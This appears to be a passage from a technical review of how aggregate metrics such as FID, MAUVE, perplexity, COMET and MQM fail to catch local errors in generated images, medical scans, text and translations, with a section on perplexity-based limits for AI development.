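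Sobieski and colleagues tested their detector on 128 generated hands that one person had labelled as correct or malformed. It separated the two groups better than the variance detector did. They used the noise level that worked best for their detector and the window of steps that worked best for the variance detector, so both would probably do somewhat worse on new hands.

Both detectors were weak on other images. ROC AUC, a common measure of a detector, is the probability that a random faulty image gets a higher score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

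| Generated images | Trajectory variance | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The variance detector's 0.58 on simple shapes is surprisingly low, given that those images follow the design Aithal and colleagues used. Sobieski and colleagues trained a different model and sampled it differently, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the detector's success depends heavily on the set-up.

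To test whether the link between high dimension and malformed hands is causal, Sobieski and colleagues changed the sampling so that, late in the process, it pushes an image towards a lower dimension if the image's estimated dimension is unusually high. Two annotators compared images that different methods had made from the same starting noise. The share of malformed hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, which is good evidence that the dimension matters. The annotators also put the corrected hands among the best in their group 68% of the time, against 40% for the originals. They did not know which method was which, but each method always appeared in the same place on the screen, so they could have come to expect better hands in one position.

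FID worsened slightly, from 16.3 to 16.6. The contrast was sharper with a model trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The correction reduced malformed hands from 43.8% to 7.8%, while FID rose from 18.8 to 18.9. Sobieski and colleagues also tested a rival method from Tian, Jin and colleagues' *RODS*, which looks for risky sampling steps and adjusts them. One version had the best FID, 17.9, so anyone choosing by FID would have picked it, even though 41.4% of its hands were malformed, about five times the rate with the correction.

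Two diversity metrics also fell after the correction, mostly because the malformed hands had been raising the scores. When Sobieski and colleagues compared only correct hands, the difference almost vanished, which suggests that the correction does not make all hands look alike.

FID agreed with the annotators on simple shapes, as it had agreed with the counter on CountHalluSet's rendered objects. There the correction reduced faulty images from 25.8% to 9.4% and improved FID from 27.5 to 23.3. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that extra shapes produce outliers large enough to raise the score.

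The correction also helped Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator, draw open hands from a detailed prompt. Three annotators judged 64 images from each method, and the share with malformed hands fell from 77.1% to 53.1%. No single setting worked for every picture. In a model that can draw almost anything, a valid hand in front of an intricate pattern may have the same local dimension as a six-fingered hand against a plain wall, so a fixed threshold cannot reliably separate them.

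## Brain scans with blurred tumour edges

Seeing that a tumour's edge is wrong in a brain scan takes training, unlike counting fingers. Doctors use that edge to measure growth and to decide which tissue to remove or irradiate. Because real scans are scarce and private, researchers generate synthetic ones, mainly to train other medical software. Software that learns from badly drawn edges may reproduce them.

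In *Metrics that matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual metrics respond to such an error. They altered only the tumour in real magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, blurring its boundary or changing its internal brightness by increasing amounts. They then computed about twenty metrics, including FID and spatial FID, the variant that keeps part of an image's layout.

Deo and colleagues also ran a segmentation model to outline the tumour in each scan. The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The score for the tumour outlines fell from 0.948 on the original scans to 0.845 under the strongest blur and 0.881 under the strongest brightness change. They report that FID, spatial FID and most of the other metrics barely changed.

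### What the heat map can establish

The main evidence for that claim is a heat map, a grid that shows numbers as colours. Each row holds 19 values, one per metric. Each value appears to be the metric's change minus the row's average, divided by the row's standard deviation. This puts metrics with different units on one scale but also makes every value depend on the other 18.

Suppose one metric in a row of 19 changes by 100 and the others do not change. After standardising, the first gets √18, or about 4.24, which is the highest value possible in a row of that length, and the others get about −0.24. If a second metric also doubles from 1 to 2, it gets −0.19, and a reader could hardly distinguish its colour from that of the unchanged metrics.

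A row full of values near −0.24 therefore means that one metric changed far more than the rest, in whatever units it uses, though the rest may have changed too. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of Fréchet distances for microscope images of tissue, rescales the results in its chart for each feature network so that the most disruptive alteration gets 1. It similarly cautions that these values are not comparable in absolute terms between networks.

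Showing that FID is insensitive to a blurred tumour requires knowing both how much the blur changes the raw score and how much the score differs between two random samples of unaltered scans. A rise of 0.5 would be large if such samples usually differed by 0.1, but meaningless if they differed by 2. The claim is quite plausible, but the heat map gives neither number and so is weak evidence for it. *M3-Score* nevertheless cites the study as demonstrating that most standard metrics are insensitive to distorted tumour boundaries.

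The segmentation score has a weakness too, because it is a prediction. A model called EvanySeg takes an image and a proposed outline and estimates the Dice score the outline would get against a correct one. Generated scans need such an estimate because no expert has outlined their tumours. But the estimate could fall either because the outline got worse or because blurred tumours differ from the images EvanySeg was trained on. The altered scans came from BraTS, a public collection in which experts have marked the tumours, so comparing the proposed outlines with those marks could show whether the outlines got worse.

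Deo and colleagues call the drop in segmentation quality limited. Tumour scans generated by a diffusion model scored 0.78 and those generated by a GAN scored 0.56, both lower than even the most blurred real scans.

### How a whole scan hides a small lesion

Deo and colleagues altered tumours throughout the set, so rarity cannot explain a weak response from FID. The tumour's share of each scan might. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) calculates this kind of dilution for a simpler metric, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR compares a reconstructed scan with the true one point by point, and a higher value is better. If a lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, and its mean squared error is r times that of the rest, the lesion's extra error lowers PSNR by

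10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels.

In the review's calculation, an error a hundred times larger inside the lesion than elsewhere lowers the quality score by only 0.027 to 0.036 decibels. That drop corresponds to a lesion filling six to eight parts in 100,000 of the volume, or roughly a tenth of a millilitre in an adult brain. Both figures are calculated assuming uniform error outside the lesion, and neither was measured on real reconstructions.

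The result depends heavily on the lesion's size. If the lesion filled 5% of the volume, the same error would lower PSNR by 7.7 decibels, an obvious drop. Many brain tumours are large, but a blurred boundary affects only a thin shell around them. PSNR also doesn't account for the direction of an error. Erasing a bright lesion lowers PSNR as much as adding equally strong false brightness elsewhere, although a doctor might consider the missed lesion much worse.

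FID has no equally simple formula, but *FlowLet* (2026), a paper on generating brain scans, warns that uninformative voxels (3D pixels) can dominate it. One response is to compute FID on the tumour alone. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) did this for synthetic kidney tumours inserted into real CT scans, where almost everything outside the tumour was genuine.

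Even with cropping, FID was not a good guide to how useful the generated tumours were for training. The study compared generators that worked on single slices (2D), slices with some neighbouring context (2.5D) and whole blocks (3D). The tumours they generated were used as extra training data for a segmentation model. The 2D and 2.5D methods had similar FIDs, but the 2D tumours were substantially less useful for training. The 3D method had the worst FID but was about as useful as 2.5D. One likely reason is that FID was computed on 2D crops, which cannot show whether a tumour continues properly from one slice to the next.

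### Running a medical model on each scan

Most of these studies recommend task-based evaluation, which measures how well the scans serve their intended use. The kidney study comes closest to actual use by training a segmenter on synthetic tumours and testing it on real ones. However, this produces one result for the whole training set and does not identify the bad scans. Running an existing medical model on every generated scan does identify them, so it can serve as a per-instance check.

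*NodMAISI* (2025) used two generators to reproduce chest CT scans with lung nodules at specified places, then ran a nodule detector on the real and generated scans. Of 43 nodules smaller than 10 millimetres, the detector found all 43 in the real scans, 30 in scans from the new generator, also called NodMAISI, and two in scans from the older MAISI-v2. FID correctly ranked NodMAISI above MAISI-v2, but a developer could not have learned from the score that the older generator was leaving out small nodules.

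Segmentation is harder to interpret, because a segmenter that has learned normal anatomy can draw it even on very poor images. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Brain MRI Generators*, trained six generators on the same MRI scans and produced 400 scans with each. One generator, VAE-GAN, produced blurry scans, but the segmenter still drew realistic brain regions on them, so measurements of those regions could have made the anatomy look fine.

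Wu and colleagues therefore used the segmenter's own reliability estimates for eight parts of the brain. They rejected a scan if any estimate fell below 0.65. About 5% of real scans also failed this test. The table shows the results alongside FID scores computed using three feature networks. These scores are on a different scale from FID scores for photographs.

| Generator | FID, ResNet101 | FID, ResNet50 trained on 23 datasets | FID, other ResNet50 | Scans passing the reliability check |
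|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GAN | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.400 | 0.75% |
| α-WGAN | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.480 | 83.25% |
| HA-GAN | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 100% |
| MONAI-LDM | 0.300 | 1.420 | 1.870 | 86% |
| MedSyn | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 99% |
| cDPM | 0.019 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 97.25% |

With the network trained on 23 datasets, VAE-GAN had a better FID than cDPM, even though only three of VAE-GAN's 400 scans passed. cDPM had the better FID with the other two networks. A reader who saw only one of these columns couldn't tell that the ranking depended on the network.

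Wu and colleagues compared the anatomy of scans from HA-GAN, MedSyn and cDPM, the only models that produced enough reliable scans. They measured the volumes of 49 brain regions, and cDPM came closest to real brains in 38 of them. Some of the same researchers had developed cDPM, so an independent comparison would be useful. Every HA-GAN scan passed the reliability check despite looking worse than the MedSyn and cDPM scans, so the check works better for filtering than for ranking.

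### A baseline from real patients

*WASABI* (Jafrasteh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) supplies the kind of baseline that the tumour heat map lacks. Its metric segments each brain, adjusts regional volumes for head size, and averages the left and right sides to get 52 numbers per brain. It then compares real and synthetic sets using the FID formula, with these volumes as the features.

They first tested the metric on real scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They drew 500 scans from each of two groups, computed the distance between the groups, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared two random groups of healthy people to get a baseline for the distances chance alone could produce. When they compared healthy people with patients who had mild cognitive impairment, the FIDs overlapped considerably with that baseline, while WASABI separated the two comparisons. This is better evidence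 of FID's insensitivity than the heat map, although it concerns anatomical differences across the brain rather than the edge of a tumour.

The researchers then compared the output of several generators with scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A second collection of real scans scored closer to UK Biobank on WASABI than any generator's output did. On FID, one generator, a latent diffusion model, scored closer than those real scans. That model was the only one trained on UK Biobank, so it may have scored well on FID because its images matched the look of those from the study's scanners.

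Similar averages can also hide differences in anatomy. In *MedForj* (2025), a study of another family of brain scan generators, three versions produced scans in which the average volumes of the thalamus, putamen and cerebellar cortex were within roughly 1% of the real averages. Yet even the closest generated set had a WASABI distance 6.4 times that between two real sets.

### People, cars and fences missing from generated scenes

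*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) had applied the same idea to ordinary pictures several years earlier. It used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the total area of each kind in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. In pictures of churches from a model called Progressive GAN, people, cars and fences took up less area than in the training images.

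The method also showed how bedroom generators differed. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those about right but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues also applied the FID formula to the object areas to get a single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance. It was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two samples of real bedrooms. Developers can rank the models by this number, but they need the list of objects to fix one.

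The researchers took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce. If those layers cannot produce an object, neither can the full generator, because every image it makes passes through them. The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a poor search probably did not cause the gaps.

The people and fences were absent rather than smeared, and the rest of the scene looked normal. A person rating one of these churches would see nothing wrong, because a church can have no people in front of it. Only a comparison of many pictures reveals the omission. A detector could find a missing lung nodule in a single scan, however, because each scan came with a request for a nodule at a known place.

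### What segmentation overlooks

A segmenter can only label the categories it has, so a person with six fingers is still labelled as a person and covers about the same area. WASABI's 52 volumes are all of normal brain regions, with none for a tumour, so the metric cannot directly detect a blurred tumour edge. It also uses FID's formula, so it has the weakness that Chen demonstrated with visual noise.

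Good segmentation is weak evidence that a set of scans is varied or original. Deo and colleagues found that their segmentation test did not detect copied training data or changed proportions of different kinds of scan. Other metrics did react, but FID and KID could wrongly improve when the set contained copies. Deo and colleagues found it more useful to measure how many images are authentic rather than near-duplicates of training data. To detect lost variety, they suggest recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generated set covers.

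High segmentation scores can also be ambiguous. In a test on blood vessels in the brain, scans from a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator known for smooth, blurry images, scored 0.86, while a GAN's scored 0.67. The image metrics gave a different order. Deo and colleagues take this as a sign that scans can differ from real ones and still be adequate for a particular task. But judging from Wu and colleagues' blurry scans, the segmenter may instead have drawn plausible vessels where the image showed little detail, and EvanySeg may have scored them highly. Experts could check this by outlining the vessels in a sample of the generated scans. A good result would still apply only to finding vessels, and the same scans might be useless for training software to recognise a tumour.

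## Ten nonsense words in a passage of generated text

A reader would immediately notice ten words of gibberish at the start of an otherwise well-written generated paragraph. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, put such gibberish at the start of a thousand paragraphs and computed MAUVE, a distributional metric for text that is roughly equivalent to FID for images. The score hardly changed, but it fell almost to zero when they put the gibberish at the end instead.

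### How MAUVE compares two sets of texts

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE for open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, where there is no single correct answer to compare with.

1. Collect a set of human-written texts and a set of generated ones, usually thousands of each.
2. Run every text through an existing language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and keep the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token. These are the text's features.
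3. Pool the two sets and group texts with similar features into clusters. He and colleagues used one cluster for every ten generated texts.
4. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones.
5. Mix the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, compute how far P and Q are from it, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence: KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the clusters j.
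6. Plot the point (exp(−5 KL(Q‖R)), exp(−5 KL(P‖R))) for each mixture. The points form a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score.

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. Mixing P and Q avoids the infinite value that a direct comparison would give if any cluster contained texts from only one set. The first coordinate falls when the model generates text unlike anything people write, and the second falls when people write text unlike anything the model generates.

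Rare failures are hard to detect with MAUVE. Suppose 1% of the generated texts fall into a cluster with no human texts, while the rest match perfectly. MAUVE would be about 0.999, compared with about 0.91 if 10% fell into that cluster. He and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs on undamaged text, so a fault in one text out of a hundred would be indistinguishable from noise even if the features captured it perfectly.

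### The same damage in three places

He and colleagues took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. Half served as the human reference, and the other half stood in for generated text, so that any fault in them would be one the researchers added. In every paragraph of the second half, they either shuffled ten consecutive tokens or replaced them with random ones. They computed MAUVE with features from the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

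| Damage to each paragraph | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens, start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens, middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens, end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

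With GPT-2 features, random tokens at the start lowered the score by 0.012, which is less than the standard deviation between runs for that test (0.016). The same change at the end lowered it by 0.956.

The reason is that MAUVE represents a whole text by its last token, and GPT-2's numbers for that token depend mostly on the words just before it. He et al. plotted the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to another token's numbers. GPT-2 put most of its weight on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa put a lot on particular tokens regardless of their position. The plots cover only two paragraphs, which would be weak evidence alone, but the scores in the table fit the explanation well.

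Every column used the same clustering method and curve, so the features caused the failure, and taking them from a different network fixed it. Rarity cannot explain the failure, because every paragraph was damaged. The small size of the damage cannot explain it either, because the same ten tokens made the score much worse when they came last.

The repaired versions have a different weakness. If ten bad tokens out of 256 lower the score to 0.037, pure gibberish could hardly score much lower. A very low MAUVE score therefore shows that two sets are easy to tell apart, but not how bad the generated texts are. MAUVE with ELECTRA features also penalised missing articles and prepositions much more heavily than other metrics did, and He and colleagues suggest that this version needs calibrating.

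With RoBERTa features, the score still failed another test, in which He and colleagues swapped pairs of sentences within each paragraph but left the last sentence in place. The score fell steadily as they swapped more pairs only when it used ELECTRA features, not GPT-2 or RoBERTa features.

The usual way of validating a metric had not exposed these problems. Researchers check whether a metric ranks text generators in the same order as people do, and MAUVE does this well. He et al. repeated such a check with eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with human judgements of how human-like the texts were was 0.952 with GPT-2 features and 0.976 with ELECTRA features. With eight items, these values mean that the GPT-2 version put two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and the ELECTRA version put one. A metric can evidently rank whole systems almost perfectly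 and still miss nonsense at the start of every paragraph, probably because better systems tend to improve a text throughout.

### What the clusters leave out

In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) investigated why MAUVE agrees with people. They concluded that the clusters matter most and the curve is unnecessary, since simpler divergences computed on the same clusters worked as well or better. They also showed exactly what clustering discards:

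divergence between texts = divergence between clusters + divergence within clusters

Cluster-based metrics like MAUVE measure only the first term on the right. If a generator wrote 1947 wherever it should have written 1974, and no text changed cluster, the score would stay the same.

Pimentel and colleagues altered texts and clustered them again to find out which changes do move a text to another cluster. Rearranging the sentences had a noticeable effect, but removing every "a", "an" and "the" had no significant effect. The first result seems to conflict with the sentence-swapping test. This may be because He and colleagues kept the last sentence fixed, and the features come from the last token.

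Pimentel and colleagues suggest that ignoring missing articles may even be an advantage, because good models rarely make grammatical mistakes and coherence is more useful for ranking them. They acknowledge that it also makes the metric easier to game. This insensitivity is clearly a disadvantage for finding local failures. A wrong digit changes a text much less than removing every article does, so there is little reason to expect these clusters to reflect it, although neither study tested that.

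### One wrong digit in a thousand tokens

Developers use perplexity, which doesn't involve clusters, in two ways. To evaluate a model, they measure how well it predicts existing text, so the calculation doesn't include the model's own writing. To evaluate generated text, they have a second model compute the perplexity of that text and treat a low value as a sign of quality.

If a model has an average loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) on a text of 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is e² = 7.39. If the model assigns high probability to the wrong digit at one position, so that the loss there is 10 instead of 0.1, the average loss rises by 9.9/1,000 and the perplexity rises from 7.39 to 7.46.

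Lowering the probability of every token by 1% would also give 7.46, so the score cannot distinguish a slightly lower probability on every token from a large error on a single digit.

Averaging over fewer tokens reduces this dilution. Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL, a perplexity variant that Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses far fewer tokens and might avoid much of the problem. Paloma, a benchmark that Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build, measures perplexity on 546 separate domains of English and code. A model that is weak in one programming language gets a poor score for that language, but a wrong digit still barely changes the average for its domain.

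The other problem is that perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each always gives its chosen answer the same probability. The first is right 90% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 99%, so its average loss is −0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01, or 0.47. The second is right 85% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 85%, so its average loss is 0.42. The second model therefore has the better perplexity, although it makes 50% more errors.

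Veličković and colleagues observed this in a small model trained to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 updates and compared the copies' log-perplexity with their accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A developer could have used perplexity to choose a copy for the familiar lengths, but not for longer strings.

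### Common phrases that beat human writing

Scoring generated text with a second model leads to a stranger failure. He et al. collected the most frequent four-token phrases in their Wikipedia text and joined random selections of them into 256-token passages. One passage includes the words "in the middle of the site of the the course of the".

GPT-2 gave real Wikipedia paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6, where lower is better. Nonsense passages built from the 100 most common phrases scored 18.2, those built from the top 50 scored 11.6, and those built from the top ten scored 4.5. A similar score computed with RoBERTa was also better for the top-ten and top-50 nonsense than for the human writing, but not for the top-100 nonsense.

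The nonsense gets a better perplexity because most of each phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. Suppose the first token of every phrase has a loss of 5, and each of the other three has a loss of 0.3. The average is 1.475, which gives a perplexity of about 4.4. GPT-2's loss does rise at each break between phrases, but the three easy tokens that follow bring the average down, which hides the fault even though it runs through the entire text.

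A simple targeted probe used by He and colleagues detects the nonsense by measuring how often four-token sequences repeat within a text. The repetition score was 0.02 for the human paragraphs, 0.12 for nonsense from the top 100 phrases, and 0.54 for nonsense from the top ten.

A text's perplexity also depends on which model scores it. He and colleagues fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had them continue passages. When the original small GPT-2 scored the results, the small version's text had the best (lowest) perplexity, 21.1, and the large version's had the worst, 24.4. OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another developer, reversed that order, with 24.2 for the small version and 17.2 for the large one. The researchers advise against scoring a generator with the model it is built on.

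### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

Averaging is less of a problem for tracking a model's overall ability, because a general improvement changes the predictions for many tokens. Pachocki used perplexity for this purpose in November 2026. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so the loss can indicate progress even when nobody knows which abilities to test for.

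A change that looks small in an average metric can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity on its held-out code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

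The wrong digit added 0.0099 to the average loss. After early 2026, the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures falls by 0.156 a year. If every thousand tokens contained one such error, correcting them would improve the score by as much as about three weeks of progress at that rate. If only one thousand-token text in a hundred contained one, the improvement would equal less than six hours of progress.

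Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic and published the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A limit on loss would give developers an incentive to get more out of that later stage, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

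According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

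In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He used perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Together, the two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same held for the leading private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

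Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text made little difference to the estimate. This is evidence against one objection to OpenAI's figures, that a loss measured on code might mostly reflect more training on code.

Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 20 nats on a sentence, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their average losses are 2.0 and 1.43 nats per token. Ivanov adjusted for the difference in tokens, and any shared limit would have to do the same.

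A developer checking whether a particular answer is right needs the losses on individual tokens rather than their average. If the correct text is available, a digit with a loss of 10 stands out in a passage that averages 2.0. For a new answer there is often no correct text to compare with, and the losses on the generated tokens can be misleading, because a model can give a wrong digit a high probability and therefore a low loss.

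## Translations with a wrong number or name

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that COMET, a leading translation metric, is only weakly sensitive to errors such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. Anyone who reads both languages should be able to catch these errors easily by checking the translation against its source.

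COMET is a neural network that computes one score from a source sentence, a machine translation and a reference translation written by a person. Its developers trained it to predict the scores people had given earlier machine translations. Its scores agree with human scores better than those of older metrics such as BLEU and chrF++, which count the words or character strings that a translation shares with the reference.

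### Searching for translations that COMET overrates

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for blind spots by using the metric to select translations:

1. Train one model to translate from German to English and another for the opposite direction.
2. For each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, draw 100 random translations from the model.
3. Score each translation with the metric, using the others in the pool as stand-in references, and average the scores.
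4. Keep the translation with the highest average.

This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is normally used to produce good translations. It also exposes a metric's weaknesses, because it can select translations with faults that the metric overlooks.

One German sentence says that a musician called Green left a band in 1970. From 100 candidate translations, COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980," while chrF++ selected a clumsier sentence with the right year. In another case, the translation COMET selected misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene." COMET selected such translations even when most of the candidates had the right number or name.

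Amrhein and Sennrich used a script to find mismatched numbers and then checked them by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations selected by BLEU and 4.6% in those selected by chrF++. The rate was 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. These rates don't measure how often translation software gets numbers wrong, because random samples contain more errors than its usual output.

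A second test measured how a single change affected the metric's score. Replacing one digit in a correct translation lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a wrong digit affected the score much less than a translator's choice of words did. The gap between digits and nouns remained when Amrhein and Sennrich used human translations as the references.

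An earlier test from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, had suggested that COMET handled numbers well. COMET mostly gave a correct human translation a better score than a copy with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because a wrong number does lower the score, but usually by too little to outweigh the other differences between two real candidates.

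This failure is mainly feature blindness. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways. They retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples containing wrong numbers and names, each with a lowered score. This helped, but translations selected with the retrained metric still had more number mismatches than those selected with BLEU. The study covers one metric and one pair of languages.

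### What later metrics changed

Many newer metrics use large language models, which are good at ranking translation systems but less reliable on individual translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics with human scores. GPT-4.1, prompted to rate translations, agreed with the human scores more than chrF did when ranking systems (0.849 against 0.789), but less when ranking translations of the same passage (0.489 against 0.554). The passages were long and deliberately difficult, which may partly explain this unusual result.

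Developers also tune translation systems to score well on particular metrics, which carries the same risk as in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that had probably been tuned this way, agreement between a 2022 version of COMET and human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

Some metrics now also mark the faulty words. xCOMET scores a translation and labels the errors in it. GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, lists each error with its severity, its type and enough surrounding text to locate it. Both were trained on errors that people had marked.

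### How experts mark errors

The most detailed common method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators read each segment, usually a sentence or short paragraph, in the context of its document. They highlight every error, or the five most severe if there are more, and give each a type and a severity. The types include mistranslation, omission, grammar, awkward style and wrong name format. An error is major if it may mislead the reader or appears in a prominent place, and minor if it is noticeable but does not change the meaning.

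A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. Translators can also label a segment as too garbled to mark, which adds 25. The segment's score is the total, averaged over the annotators, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

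Suppose a German leaflet tells patients to take 5 mg twice a day after meals. The table shows two translations, with invented ratings from someone who scores each as a whole and is impressed by fluent English.

| Translation | Overall rating out of 100 | Marked errors | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg twice a day after meals. | 90 | "50": major mistranslation | 5 |
| Take two times daily 5 mg after the eating in. | 65 | "two times daily" and "the eating": minor style errors; "in": minor grammar error | 3 |

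The fluent translation gets the higher overall rating, although it gives ten times the correct dose. It scores worse under MQM. Because at most five errors are marked per segment, a segment with only minor errors can at worst tie with one that has a single major error.

MQM catches a wrong number only if the annotator notices it. Even then, a dangerous dose gets the same penalty as any other major mistranslation. The general MQM standard also has a critical level, with suggested weights of 1 for minor, 10 for major and 100 for critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped that level because what counts as critical depends on how the translation is used. There is a good case for restoring it for medical leaflets.

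One wrong dose in 1,000 segments adds only 0.005 to a system's average penalty, but the error is still marked in the data, so a developer can list and read every major mistranslation.

### How expert marking changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-evaluate translations from WMT's 2020 competition. For each language pair, six professionals marked errors in translations from ten sources, some of which were human translators. Three of the six annotated each segment. Other professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6.

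| Translation | Original WMT rank | Professionals' single score | MQM rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German: human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German: OPPO | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| English–German: eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese–English: second human translation | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English: DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The original ratings ranked one human translation last in each language pair, but MQM ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Researchers and translators provided the original English–German ratings. Crowd workers provided the Chinese–English ones, comparing each translation with a reference translation instead of the source text.

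In the middle column, professionals who gave only a single score ranked the systems almost the same way as those who marked errors, so the choice of raters probably affected the new order more than marking errors did. Marking made a bigger difference for individual segments, where the correlation between the professionals' single scores and MQM was only about 0.5. It also widened the gap between human and machine translations.

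In Chinese–English, machine translations lost 0.505 points per segment to wrongly formatted names, twice as many as human translations did. About three quarters of these errors were major.

### A cheaper way to mark errors

The MQM guidelines estimate that having three annotators rate a segment costs about one US dollar, or a third of a dollar per rating. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a reliable ranking needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Each time a developer compares new versions, the ratings would therefore cost roughly $320 per system for English–German and $1,240 for Chinese–English.

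Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without giving them a type, then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. They still make an overall judgement, but they have to look for errors first.

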